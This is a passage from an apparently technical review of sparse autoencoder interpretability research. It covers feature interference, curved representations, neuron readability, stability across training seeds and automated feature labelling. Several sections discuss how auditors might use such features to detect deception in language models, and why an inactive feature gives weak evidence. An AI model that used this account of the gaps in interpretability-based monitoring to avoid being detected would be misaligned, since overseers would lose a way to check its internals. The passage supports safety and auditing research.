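Real activations also contain many concepts at once, and the argument above counts every active direction. With 64 active features, the coherence would have to be below 1/127, or about 0.008, which is impossible for a dictionary of this size. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and they all shift the score in the same direction. In a random dictionary, a typical overlap is about 0.02, and half of the overlaps are negative.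 If 64 features are active at strength 1, the other 63 typically shift a feature's score by about 0.17, compared with almost 9 in the worst case. An SAE can therefore work well even when its dictionary is far from meeting the condition, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Coherence also ignores how often overlapping features fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure what they call effective interference:

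Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the overlap between the two directions, π is how often both features fire together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they do. If M is the same, a pair with an overlap of 0.3 that fires together on 1% of tokens interferes as much as a pair with an overlap of 0.03 that fires together on 10%, although the first pair looks ten times worse on coherence.

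For a given set of active features, Costa and Tolooshams derive four ways an SAE can deal with interference. It can make the directions of features that fire together closer to perpendicular, use the offset to cancel interference, rescale the encoder weights, or point the encoder weights in different directions from the decoder's. In experiments on Pythia-160M, the most constrained SAEs mainly reduced overlap between features that fire together. Less constrained SAEs kept more of the overlap and compensated in the encoder. This compensation is a weakness for interpretation because a fixed offset can cancel only the usual amount of interference. When a feature fires without the features that usually accompany it, its strength will be wrong.

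Some overlap between directions may also be informative. If Monday and Tuesday have similar directions because the model treats adjacent days as similar, an SAE that forced them apart would remove part of the structure researchers want to find.

### Concepts that curve

Many concepts vary along a scale or around a cycle. To see how Llama-3.1-8B stores them, Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that differed in only one respect, such as the day, the temperature in Fahrenheit or the code for a colour. They recorded the activations at the last token in layer 19 and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. Days of the week formed a circle and years a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness as a further dimension. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each formed a path with two ends. They call all these shapes manifolds.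 Prompts that vary only one thing probably produce cleaner shapes than ordinary text does, but similar findings go back at least to 2024, when Engels and colleagues reported circles for days.

A shape in a plot might have no effect on the model's behaviour. To test this, the team divided each concept's range into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved a prompt's activation in small steps from one average to the next. When they did this for temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" rose and fell smoothly in turn. Position along the path therefore affects the output. Showing that the path's curve matters would require comparing it with a straight path between the same endpoints.

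Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applies. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Neither result fits the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE would most naturally treat the first vector as one feature at four strengths, with one label, even though each strength produces a different task. Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so they may be unlike anything the model produces on ordinary text. But they show that a direction's effect on the rest of the network can be highly nonlinear, which is a reason to test a feature at the strengths at which it occurs in practice.

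### Capturing, tiling and diluting a curve

An SAE can reconstruct a curved concept without having a feature for it. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart, with d₁ pointing at Monday, can rebuild every day exactly. With ideal strengths, it needs at most two directions at a time. Monday activates d₁ with strength 1. Tuesday activates d₁ with strength 1.07 and d₂ with strength 0.90, and Sunday activates d₁ as strongly as Tuesday does. A labeller who sorted texts by the strength of d₁ would see Sundays and Tuesdays above Mondays, although d₁ points exactly at Monday.

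A dictionary with one direction per day also reconstructs everything exactly, but with only one feature active at a time, so the total strength on Tuesday is 1 instead of 1.98. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features favour this solution, so training tends to make an SAE represent the circle as separate features whenever the dictionary has enough of them.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

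- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the concept's dimensions, and the whole group fires wherever the concept is present. Strengths within the group give the position on the curve.
- In shattering, each feature fires on its own stretch of the curve and hardly overlaps with the others.
- In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, several fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole.

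They call both shattering and dilution "tiling". In both cases, someone who reads one feature at a time sees a detector for part of the concept and can miss that the parts belong together.

Tiling could also explain some of the reconstruction error that larger dictionaries fail to remove. Suppose activations fill the whole circle and only one of seven directions can fire at a time. A point midway between two directions is about 26 degrees from each, so the reconstruction misses 19% of its squared length. Doubling the number of directions reduces this to 5%. The error falls much more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions, since with n tiles on an m-dimensional surface it shrinks roughly as n^(−2/m). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as many features. Over the range of sizes that researchers can train, this slow decline could look like the error floor that Gao and colleagues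 fitted to their results.

To find out when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on synthetic data. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 in a 128-dimensional space. Every activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and between 3 and 25 active at a time, then checked how well a few features could reconstruct each shape. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active features. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share features, and with more, redundant features covered each shape.

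The paper is less clear about where that middle lies. In one plot, capture is best near four active features, while in another, the groups of features are cleanest at about 8 to 16. The higher range fits the definition of capture better, since four of these shapes together occupy ten or eleven dimensions on average. Either way, the best setting depended on the number and dimension of the concepts present, which nobody knows for a real language model.

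On Llama-3.1-8B, the team trained five SAE designs with 32,768 or 65,536 features and kept the SAEs that explained roughly 85% or more of the variance. None achieved compact capture, because reconstructing a concept took many more features than the concept had dimensions, and the features behaved as overlapping local detectors. When the concept was calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade. A person could label each of these features correctly and still not see that the model arranges years along a helix.

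### Putting the pieces back together

If the features for one concept are scattered through the dictionary, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Grouping features by similar direction works poorly, because features that cover distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Grouping features that often fire together can also mislead, because they may reflect separate topics that often occur together in text.

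Bhalla and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each feature is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit the probability of each combination:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link that remains between two features after accounting for all the others. The coupling is positive if the two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A captured concept should produce a group of features with positive couplings, and a shattered concept should produce a group with negative couplings. A diluted concept produces a mixture of both, which makes its group the hardest to find. An algorithm searches for groups with strong couplings of either sign, and the researchers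 check that each group's activity is low-dimensional.

In the synthetic data, the method recovered the original shapes. On Llama, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Few other methods would have found that group, and it is the kind of discovery safety researchers want.

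However, the comparison with simpler methods was small. The team took the three best features for each of three known concepts and tested which of five measures correctly grouped the nine features by concept. Ising couplings did well, but so did counting how often one feature fires when another does. Cosine similarity between directions, which earlier work had used, failed. A dictionary of 32,768 features also has more than 500 million possible couplings to estimate. The team describes the approach as a workaround until someone designs an SAE that treats shapes as its basic units.

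### Does curvature explain the failures?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs result from interpreting features one at a time when only groups of them have meaning. They explain three findings this way. Different training runs find different features because many sets of features can cover the same curve. Steering with one feature works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic labelling struggles because the part of the curve that a single feature covers may have no sensible description.

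The paper offers some evidence for the first explanation. When it compared SAEs of different designs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the SAEs agreed closely on how activations were arranged along each known concept. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the paper points out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. Two good SAEs would therefore agree on how the days of the week are arranged even if their features were arbitrary.

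Curvature also can't explain every SAE failure. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, every concept was a straight direction, as SAEs assume, and one SAE still missed almost all of them.

If the claim about steering is right, moving along a curve by changing a group of features together should work better than changing only one of them. Researchers can test this, but the team's own steering experiments did not, because they used averages of activations rather than SAE features. The explanation of labels suits concepts with a natural order, such as years and colours, but whether deception has such an order is unknown. Without an independent way to identify the curve, anyone can explain a puzzling feature as part of a curve that nobody has found yet.

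Even if the explanation is right, it offers only limited support for a safety argument. If a dozen features share a curved region that represents deception, an auditor can conclude little from one of them being inactive. The auditor would first have to find the whole group, which requires the regrouping method to be reliable.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

Several designs try to build better geometric assumptions into the SAE. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) introduced archetypal SAEs, which require every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. This stops training from choosing directions in which no activation ever points. In tests on large vision models, the paper found that the rule made dictionaries much more stable (see the next section). The strict rule reduces reconstruction accuracy somewhat, but the paper reports that a relaxed version,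 in which directions may stray slightly from those averages, reconstructs as well as the best ordinary SAEs. The rule doesn't stop an SAE from tiling a curve, because each dictionary entry is still a single direction.

Other designs, such as Hindupur and colleagues' SAE, SpaDE, treat concepts as points and describe an activation by the points nearest to it. When Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained only about 62% of the variance. MFA, another alternative to direction-based SAEs, explained 55%, while the direction-based SAEs in the same comparison explained 84% to 96%.

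Landmarks also work less well when several concepts are present at once. If every activation combines a day with a colour, every landmark close to the data does too, so there may be a landmark for "red Monday" but none for "Monday". Covering seven days and ten colours can take 70 landmarks, whereas separate directions would need 17. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two concepts occupy separate dimensions and neither ever contributes zero, landmarks that cover their combined shape must stay a minimum distance from either concept's own shape. An SAE that adds up directions avoids this problem, so the assumption that concepts add up is useful even if the assumption that each is a straight line is wrong.

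### Are the neurons readable after all?

All these repairs assume that researchers need to replace the model's neurons with other units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges that premise. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks he misread it. The best-known example was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, no later layer reads that combination. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

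Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. About 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neurons looked much less interpretable in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues rated those in their one-layer model from 0 to 14 and the median score was 0. Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to neurons whose role spread during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also fired on "do it yourself". He stresses that his percentages are preliminary and depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing.

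His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) then ran more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert blocks (groups of neurons it uses selectively), the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron's role. A judge model using only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire or was random text. When they replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

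Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

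Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it fires on similar inputs, has a short description or plays one causal role. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron has one effect but fires on text about different topics, so knowing that it fired wouldn't tell a monitor whether the text was about hacking or scripture. This was the original complaint about neurons, and the new result doesn't resolve it.

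Other work supports the older view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, written at Anthropic two months before Cammarata's essay, start from the position that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They see a need for learned features, but argue that even with a perfect dictionary, features would pass information through a space with too few dimensions, which would create apparent connections between features that never interact in practice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image model, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than the main directions of variation. Cammarata could reply that the messy neurons he found were also in older architectures.

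The most direct challenge concerns the sparsity figures. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. For the model Goodfire tested, the kept share rises from 7.8% to about 18% when it includes a block of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched.

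Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation that needs 286,000 of them is hard to read. That averages more than 4,000 per layer across the model's 62 layers, whereas the SAEs on Llama discussed above used 64 to 256 features. The comparison favors SAEs, because researchers usually insert one SAE at a time, while the neuron test cut neurons in every layer at once. inneratom-ai also doesn't defend SAEs, and credits earlier work with showing that small circuits of neurons can explain particular behaviours faithfully.

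The two sides may be partly describing different places in the network. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not among the neurons. It reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. The architecture of Llama-3.1-8B fits this view. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so those vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has a clear function.

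SAEs would still be useful if neurons were readable, because many SAEs, including those that Bhalla and colleagues trained, work on the residual stream. Readable neurons would give researchers a second set of directions to compare with the SAE's, and the model certainly uses its neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) already use neurons to detect harmful text, which works better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Labels for neurons can be as wrong as labels for features, but two teams studying the same model will at least be looking at the same neurons, whereas they may find different features if each trains its own SAE.

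## Would another training run find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a seed that has nothing to do with the language model. If the SAE's dictionary lists directions that the model uses, changing the seed should change the dictionary very little. Researchers can test this by training a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed and comparing the two dictionaries.

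### Matching two dictionaries

Two runs could learn the same features in a different order, so researchers must first pair up the features to compare them. They usually measure how similar two features are by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Researchers then count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, and report them as a share of the dictionary.

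Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. They paired features once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

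Many of the unmatched features, or orphans, looked sensible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Training more SAEs reduced the share of orphans only slowly. With nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight.

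Estimates of how well features match across training runs vary a good deal with the set-up. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Even with ten times as much training data, about 8% of features still reappeared in no more than 5% of runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between seeds for a much smaller SAE, with 15 features.

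A match between two features' directions also doesn't show that they follow the same firing rule. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that firing strengths often differ between runs even where the dictionaries look fairly stable.

### What would random directions score?

Some researchers report the average similarity of the best matches instead of the share above a threshold. This average is hard to interpret without a baseline, because each feature's best match is the closest of thousands of candidates. Among N random directions in d dimensions, the closest to a given direction has a cosine similarity of roughly √(2 ln N / d). For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions that is about 0.16, so an average of 0.16 would be no evidence of agreement.

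The chance baseline is much higher in small spaces. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic test with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions. An ordinary ReLU SAE scored 0.63 against the true directions, but random directions would score about 0.6. In hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never reach 0.7, so the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found are far above chance.

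*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score random dictionaries would get. When training used limited computing power and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look converged even though the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the random baseline. With longer training, the decoder directions agreed more closely across runs, but agreement on when features fire and what they do lagged behind.

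In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that an SAE's reconstruction loss on a small transformer trained on arithmetic levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. The similarity ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random baseline. For SAEs on Pythia-410M, long enough training raised it to between 4.3 and 4.7 times the baseline. A flat reconstruction curve is therefore a poor sign that the features have settled, though these results don't imply that large published SAEs are no better than random.

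Stability scores can also be too high when the runs being compared are not independent. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this explains the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to real activations. The runs for both seeds started from identical dictionaries, so comparing them could not show that different starting points lead to the same result. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose developers told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Matches between Gemma Scope features at neighbouring layers may partly reflect this shared seed.

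### Larger dictionaries and split features

Unlike the seed, the size of the dictionary is a deliberate choice, but researchers have no agreed way to make it. A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, as happened to the base64 feature in Bricken and colleagues' work. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some splitting may occur because a concept isn't a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that an ordinary SAE must split any concept with two or more dimensions.

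Training larger SAEs does not necessarily split features into the smallest possible units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such units by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Features from large SAEs often broke down into combinations that resembled the features of a smaller SAE. For example, a feature for one jazz musician might be a sum of features for jazz, for musicians and for a nationality. By stitching together SAEs of different sizes, the team also found that small dictionaries were incomplete. They suggest either looking for another method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

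### Allowing too few active features, or too many

The limit on the number of active features (L0) matters as much. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features, however good its other settings are.

For example, suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, a and b, and each has strength 1 when present. A third of the texts contain only the first concept, a third only the second, and a third both. An SAE has two features but can use only one per text. With the true directions, it reconstructs the single-concept texts exactly but loses one concept when both are present, for an average squared error of 0.33. Keeping one feature on a and tilting the other about 32 degrees from b towards a lowers the average error to 0.13. Training would therefore favour a feature that represents neither b nor the combination of a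 and b.

If the SAE can use both features at once, the true directions reconstruct everything, but so does any pair of directions spread further apart. For example, if a is at 0 degrees and b is at 90, directions at −20 and 110 degrees also work, because both concepts lie in the wedge between them. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore no longer favors the true pair.

Song and colleagues saw both effects in synthetic data in which exactly eight features were active each time. The SAE recovered the true directions best when it also used eight features. Recovery fell sharply with fewer and declined slowly with more. They advise researchers who don't know the right number to err on the high side.

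In a real model, we can't use reconstruction quality to find the right number of active features, because it keeps improving as the limit rises. Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs with different seeds as a guide. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, raising the limit from 32 to 80 active features improved the explained variance from 0.86 to 0.90, while the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50%. But agreement can also mislead, since two runs with too tight a limit may learn the same wrong mixture of features.

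### A theory of atoms

Results like these have led many researchers to doubt that a correct dictionary exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that one may exist, and that we should expect much of the variation between training runs when an SAE is too small to hold the whole dictionary.

Peng and colleagues start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has a fixed dictionary of directions, called atoms, and every activation is a sum of at most K of them with nonnegative strengths. They prove that this dictionary is unique in a strong sense if the atoms occur in enough different combinations and their directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. No other dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly with a limit below K, and one with fewer atoms would need a limit of at least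 2K.

Real SAEs are probably far smaller than the full list of atoms, so the main result concerns dictionaries that are too small. Rank the atoms by how often they are active, and write pᵢ for the frequency of atom i. An SAE with m features and the right sparsity setting recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · (sum of the frequencies of all atoms ranked below m)

where C is a constant. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. Merging two atoms that usually occur together would save space, but the merged feature gives a poor reconstruction whenever one of them occurs alone. A good small dictionary therefore keeps the most common atoms separate, and a larger one adds rarer atoms to them.

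The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to contain. In the team's simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on real data. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a whole text into one vector.

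The first is that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger SAEs. When the team compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

The second is that SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

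The third is the most surprising, because it contradicts the usual account of splitting. A broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there is room for it beside the narrow ones. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this. In the smallest Gemini SAE, it fired on at least 88% of the words in each of the groups beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, it still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, which now had their own features. With 131,072 features, the general feature fired on at least 93% of the words in every group, and the specific features remained.

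The team attributes the dip to "molecules", its term for features that combine several atoms. When an SAE has room for one feature, that feature represents the whole family. With a little more room, the SAE learns one molecule for each child, such as "a" plus "ab", and no feature fires for the family as a whole. With enough room, the parent and children get separate features. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a sparsity limit causes much of what researchers call splitting.

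### Are frequent features stable and rare ones not?

Peng and colleagues also changed the seed for three of the Gemini SAEs, and their results look much like those of Paulo and Belrose.

| Features in the SAE | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

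The share of matched features falls as the dictionary grows, so Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. But the number of matched features rises, from 3,564 to 17,856 between the last two rows, as the recovery principle predicts. The two measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is about whether to emphasise the growing number of stable features or the faster-growing number of unstable ones.

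How often a feature fires explains much of the difference between features that persist across runs and those that don't. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues found an average similarity between runs of 0.51 for features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. In the larger SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained, if you pick one feature that persisted and one that didn't at random, the one that persisted fires more often in 80% to 92% of cases.

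Orphans tend to fire less often than features shared by all nine runs, but Paulo and Belrose found a significant number that fired more often. In the GPT-2 study, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. That gap is small, because frequencies within one dictionary can differ by a factor of thousands.

Crowding may explain part of the remainder. Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 80 directions spread through 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run divided the plane differently. The same ambiguity arises when an SAE tiles a curve. In GPT-2, unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space, but that region's effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space's,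 so the overlap is weak evidence about any particular concept.

The table also suggests that stability doesn't prove a feature is an atom. At least 32% of the features in the smallest SAE had a match in the second seed but not in every larger dictionary, so they were reproducible but still depended on the dictionary's size. The theory also has not been tested on the activations that safety researchers usually study, such as a chatbot's activation at one token, which may behave differently from an embedding of a whole text.

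### Should researchers demand consistency?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Barez and colleagues make the same recommendation in their survey. Song and colleagues consider it especially important for SAEs that many projects will reuse, and say two or three runs are enough for an estimate. They also think researchers have become too pessimistic about agreement between seeds. With well-chosen settings, their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity across runs of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

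Song and colleagues support this with a uniqueness theorem. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same data perfectly with k active features, and different sets of feature strengths always give different activations, the dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their entries. The theorem requires data that cover the possible combinations of features very thoroughly. For 16,384 features with 20 active, it uses about 10^133 examples. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. Song and colleagues accept that their results on language models are evidence of consistency but don't guarantee it.

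Paulo and Belrose take the opposite view, that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activation space and others may be just as good. One of Song and colleagues' own experiments partly supports this. When they gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, its features matched the true ones with a score of 0.95, but features from separate runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the runs had learned different good approximations to the same directions.

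This defence creates a problem for safety work. If several dictionaries are equally valid, the claim that "the model has a deception feature" depends partly on which dictionary the researcher trained. An auditor could still rely on conclusions that hold in all of them, but would have to train several to identify those conclusions.

To set a consistency requirement, researchers would also need to understand better what the scores measure. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs as the most consistent and ordinary ReLU SAEs among the least, with a score of 0.47 on Pythia-160M. But Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, as did the GPT-2 study. Features that almost never fire may explain some of the difference, since Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such features, whose directions lower the average score.

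Song and colleagues warn that a consistent feature can still give a false explanation, and that selecting for consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare but important features. A result from Gerasimov and colleagues partly addresses the first concern. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still received labels that scored well, but few of those features reappeared with a new seed.

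### When a feature is missing

Instability weakens claims that something is absent more than claims that it is present. If a feature fires, the activation contains a component that the encoder picked out, whether or not another run would have given that component its own entry. If the dictionary has no deception feature, the model may not represent deception, or training with this seed may have missed it. The Supreme Court feature was clear and easy to label, but anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that it existed.

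Finding the features that one run misses can take many more runs. If a feature appears in 5% of runs, it takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found about 100,000 features that appeared in only one run, three times the size of a single dictionary. The trend they fitted suggested that some such features would remain however many runs they added.

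Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But average loss is a poor measure of features that matter only rarely, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's experiment with rare features showed.

The recovery principle suggests a more practical approach. Because recovery depends on how common a concept is in the SAE's training data, an auditor looking for deception could train an SAE on text in which deception is frequent. Failing to find a deception feature in that SAE would be stronger evidence that the model lacks one than failing to find it in an SAE trained on web pages. This evidence would still depend on deception being a single direction and on the auditor recognising the feature from its label.

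## Does a feature fire whenever its label applies?

An auditor who searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for deception features reads their labels. A language model usually wrote each label after seeing a few dozen short texts. The label describes texts that activated the feature. It is much less informative about texts that didn't, which are the ones that matter when a monitor treats an inactive feature as a good sign.

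### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version of the usual procedure:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over a large sample of text, here 10 million tokens, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, pick some passages that made it fire. Many projects take the ones with the strongest activations.
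3. Show these passages to a language model, with the firing tokens marked, and ask it for a short label. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens each.
4. Give the label to a second model, or to the same model in a fresh prompt, along with new passages. Ask it to predict where the feature fires.
5. Score the label by how well the predictions match the feature's real behaviour.

The prediction can take several forms. In simulation scoring, the model estimates the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the true strengths. In detection scoring, the model predicts only whether a passage makes the feature fire. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on them. A label that names the right kind of token but the wrong kind of context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

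The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to describe the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on passages from the whole range of strengths were broader and sometimes too vague to be useful. A feature that never fires during the first step gets no label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired on the 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

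### Precision without recall

Suppose a feature labeled "French text" fires on 100 tokens in a corpus, and 95 of them are French. Its precision, the share of firings where the label applies, is 95%. But the corpus contains 1,000 French tokens, so its recall, the share of French tokens on which it fires, is only 9.5%.

A test that uses only top activations can measure precision but not recall. Adding random passages where the feature doesn't fire hardly helps. If the corpus has a million tokens, the feature doesn't fire on 999,900 of them, and only 905 of those are French. A test with 100 tokens where the feature fires and 100 random tokens where it doesn't would usually include none of the missed French tokens, and predictions based on the label would be about 97% correct.

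To find missed firings, researchers have to look for texts that should activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) did this without labels. They collected 15 passages on which a feature fired, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new passages like them, and measured the share of new passages that made the feature fire, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

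In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain these failures. Annotators who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for passages that had activated it.

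Most features did well on this test, but average sensitivity fell from about 0.93 in SAEs with 65,000 features to about 0.86 in those with a million. The test also left out features that fired too rarely or needed a longer context, and these made up 79% of the features in the largest SAEs.

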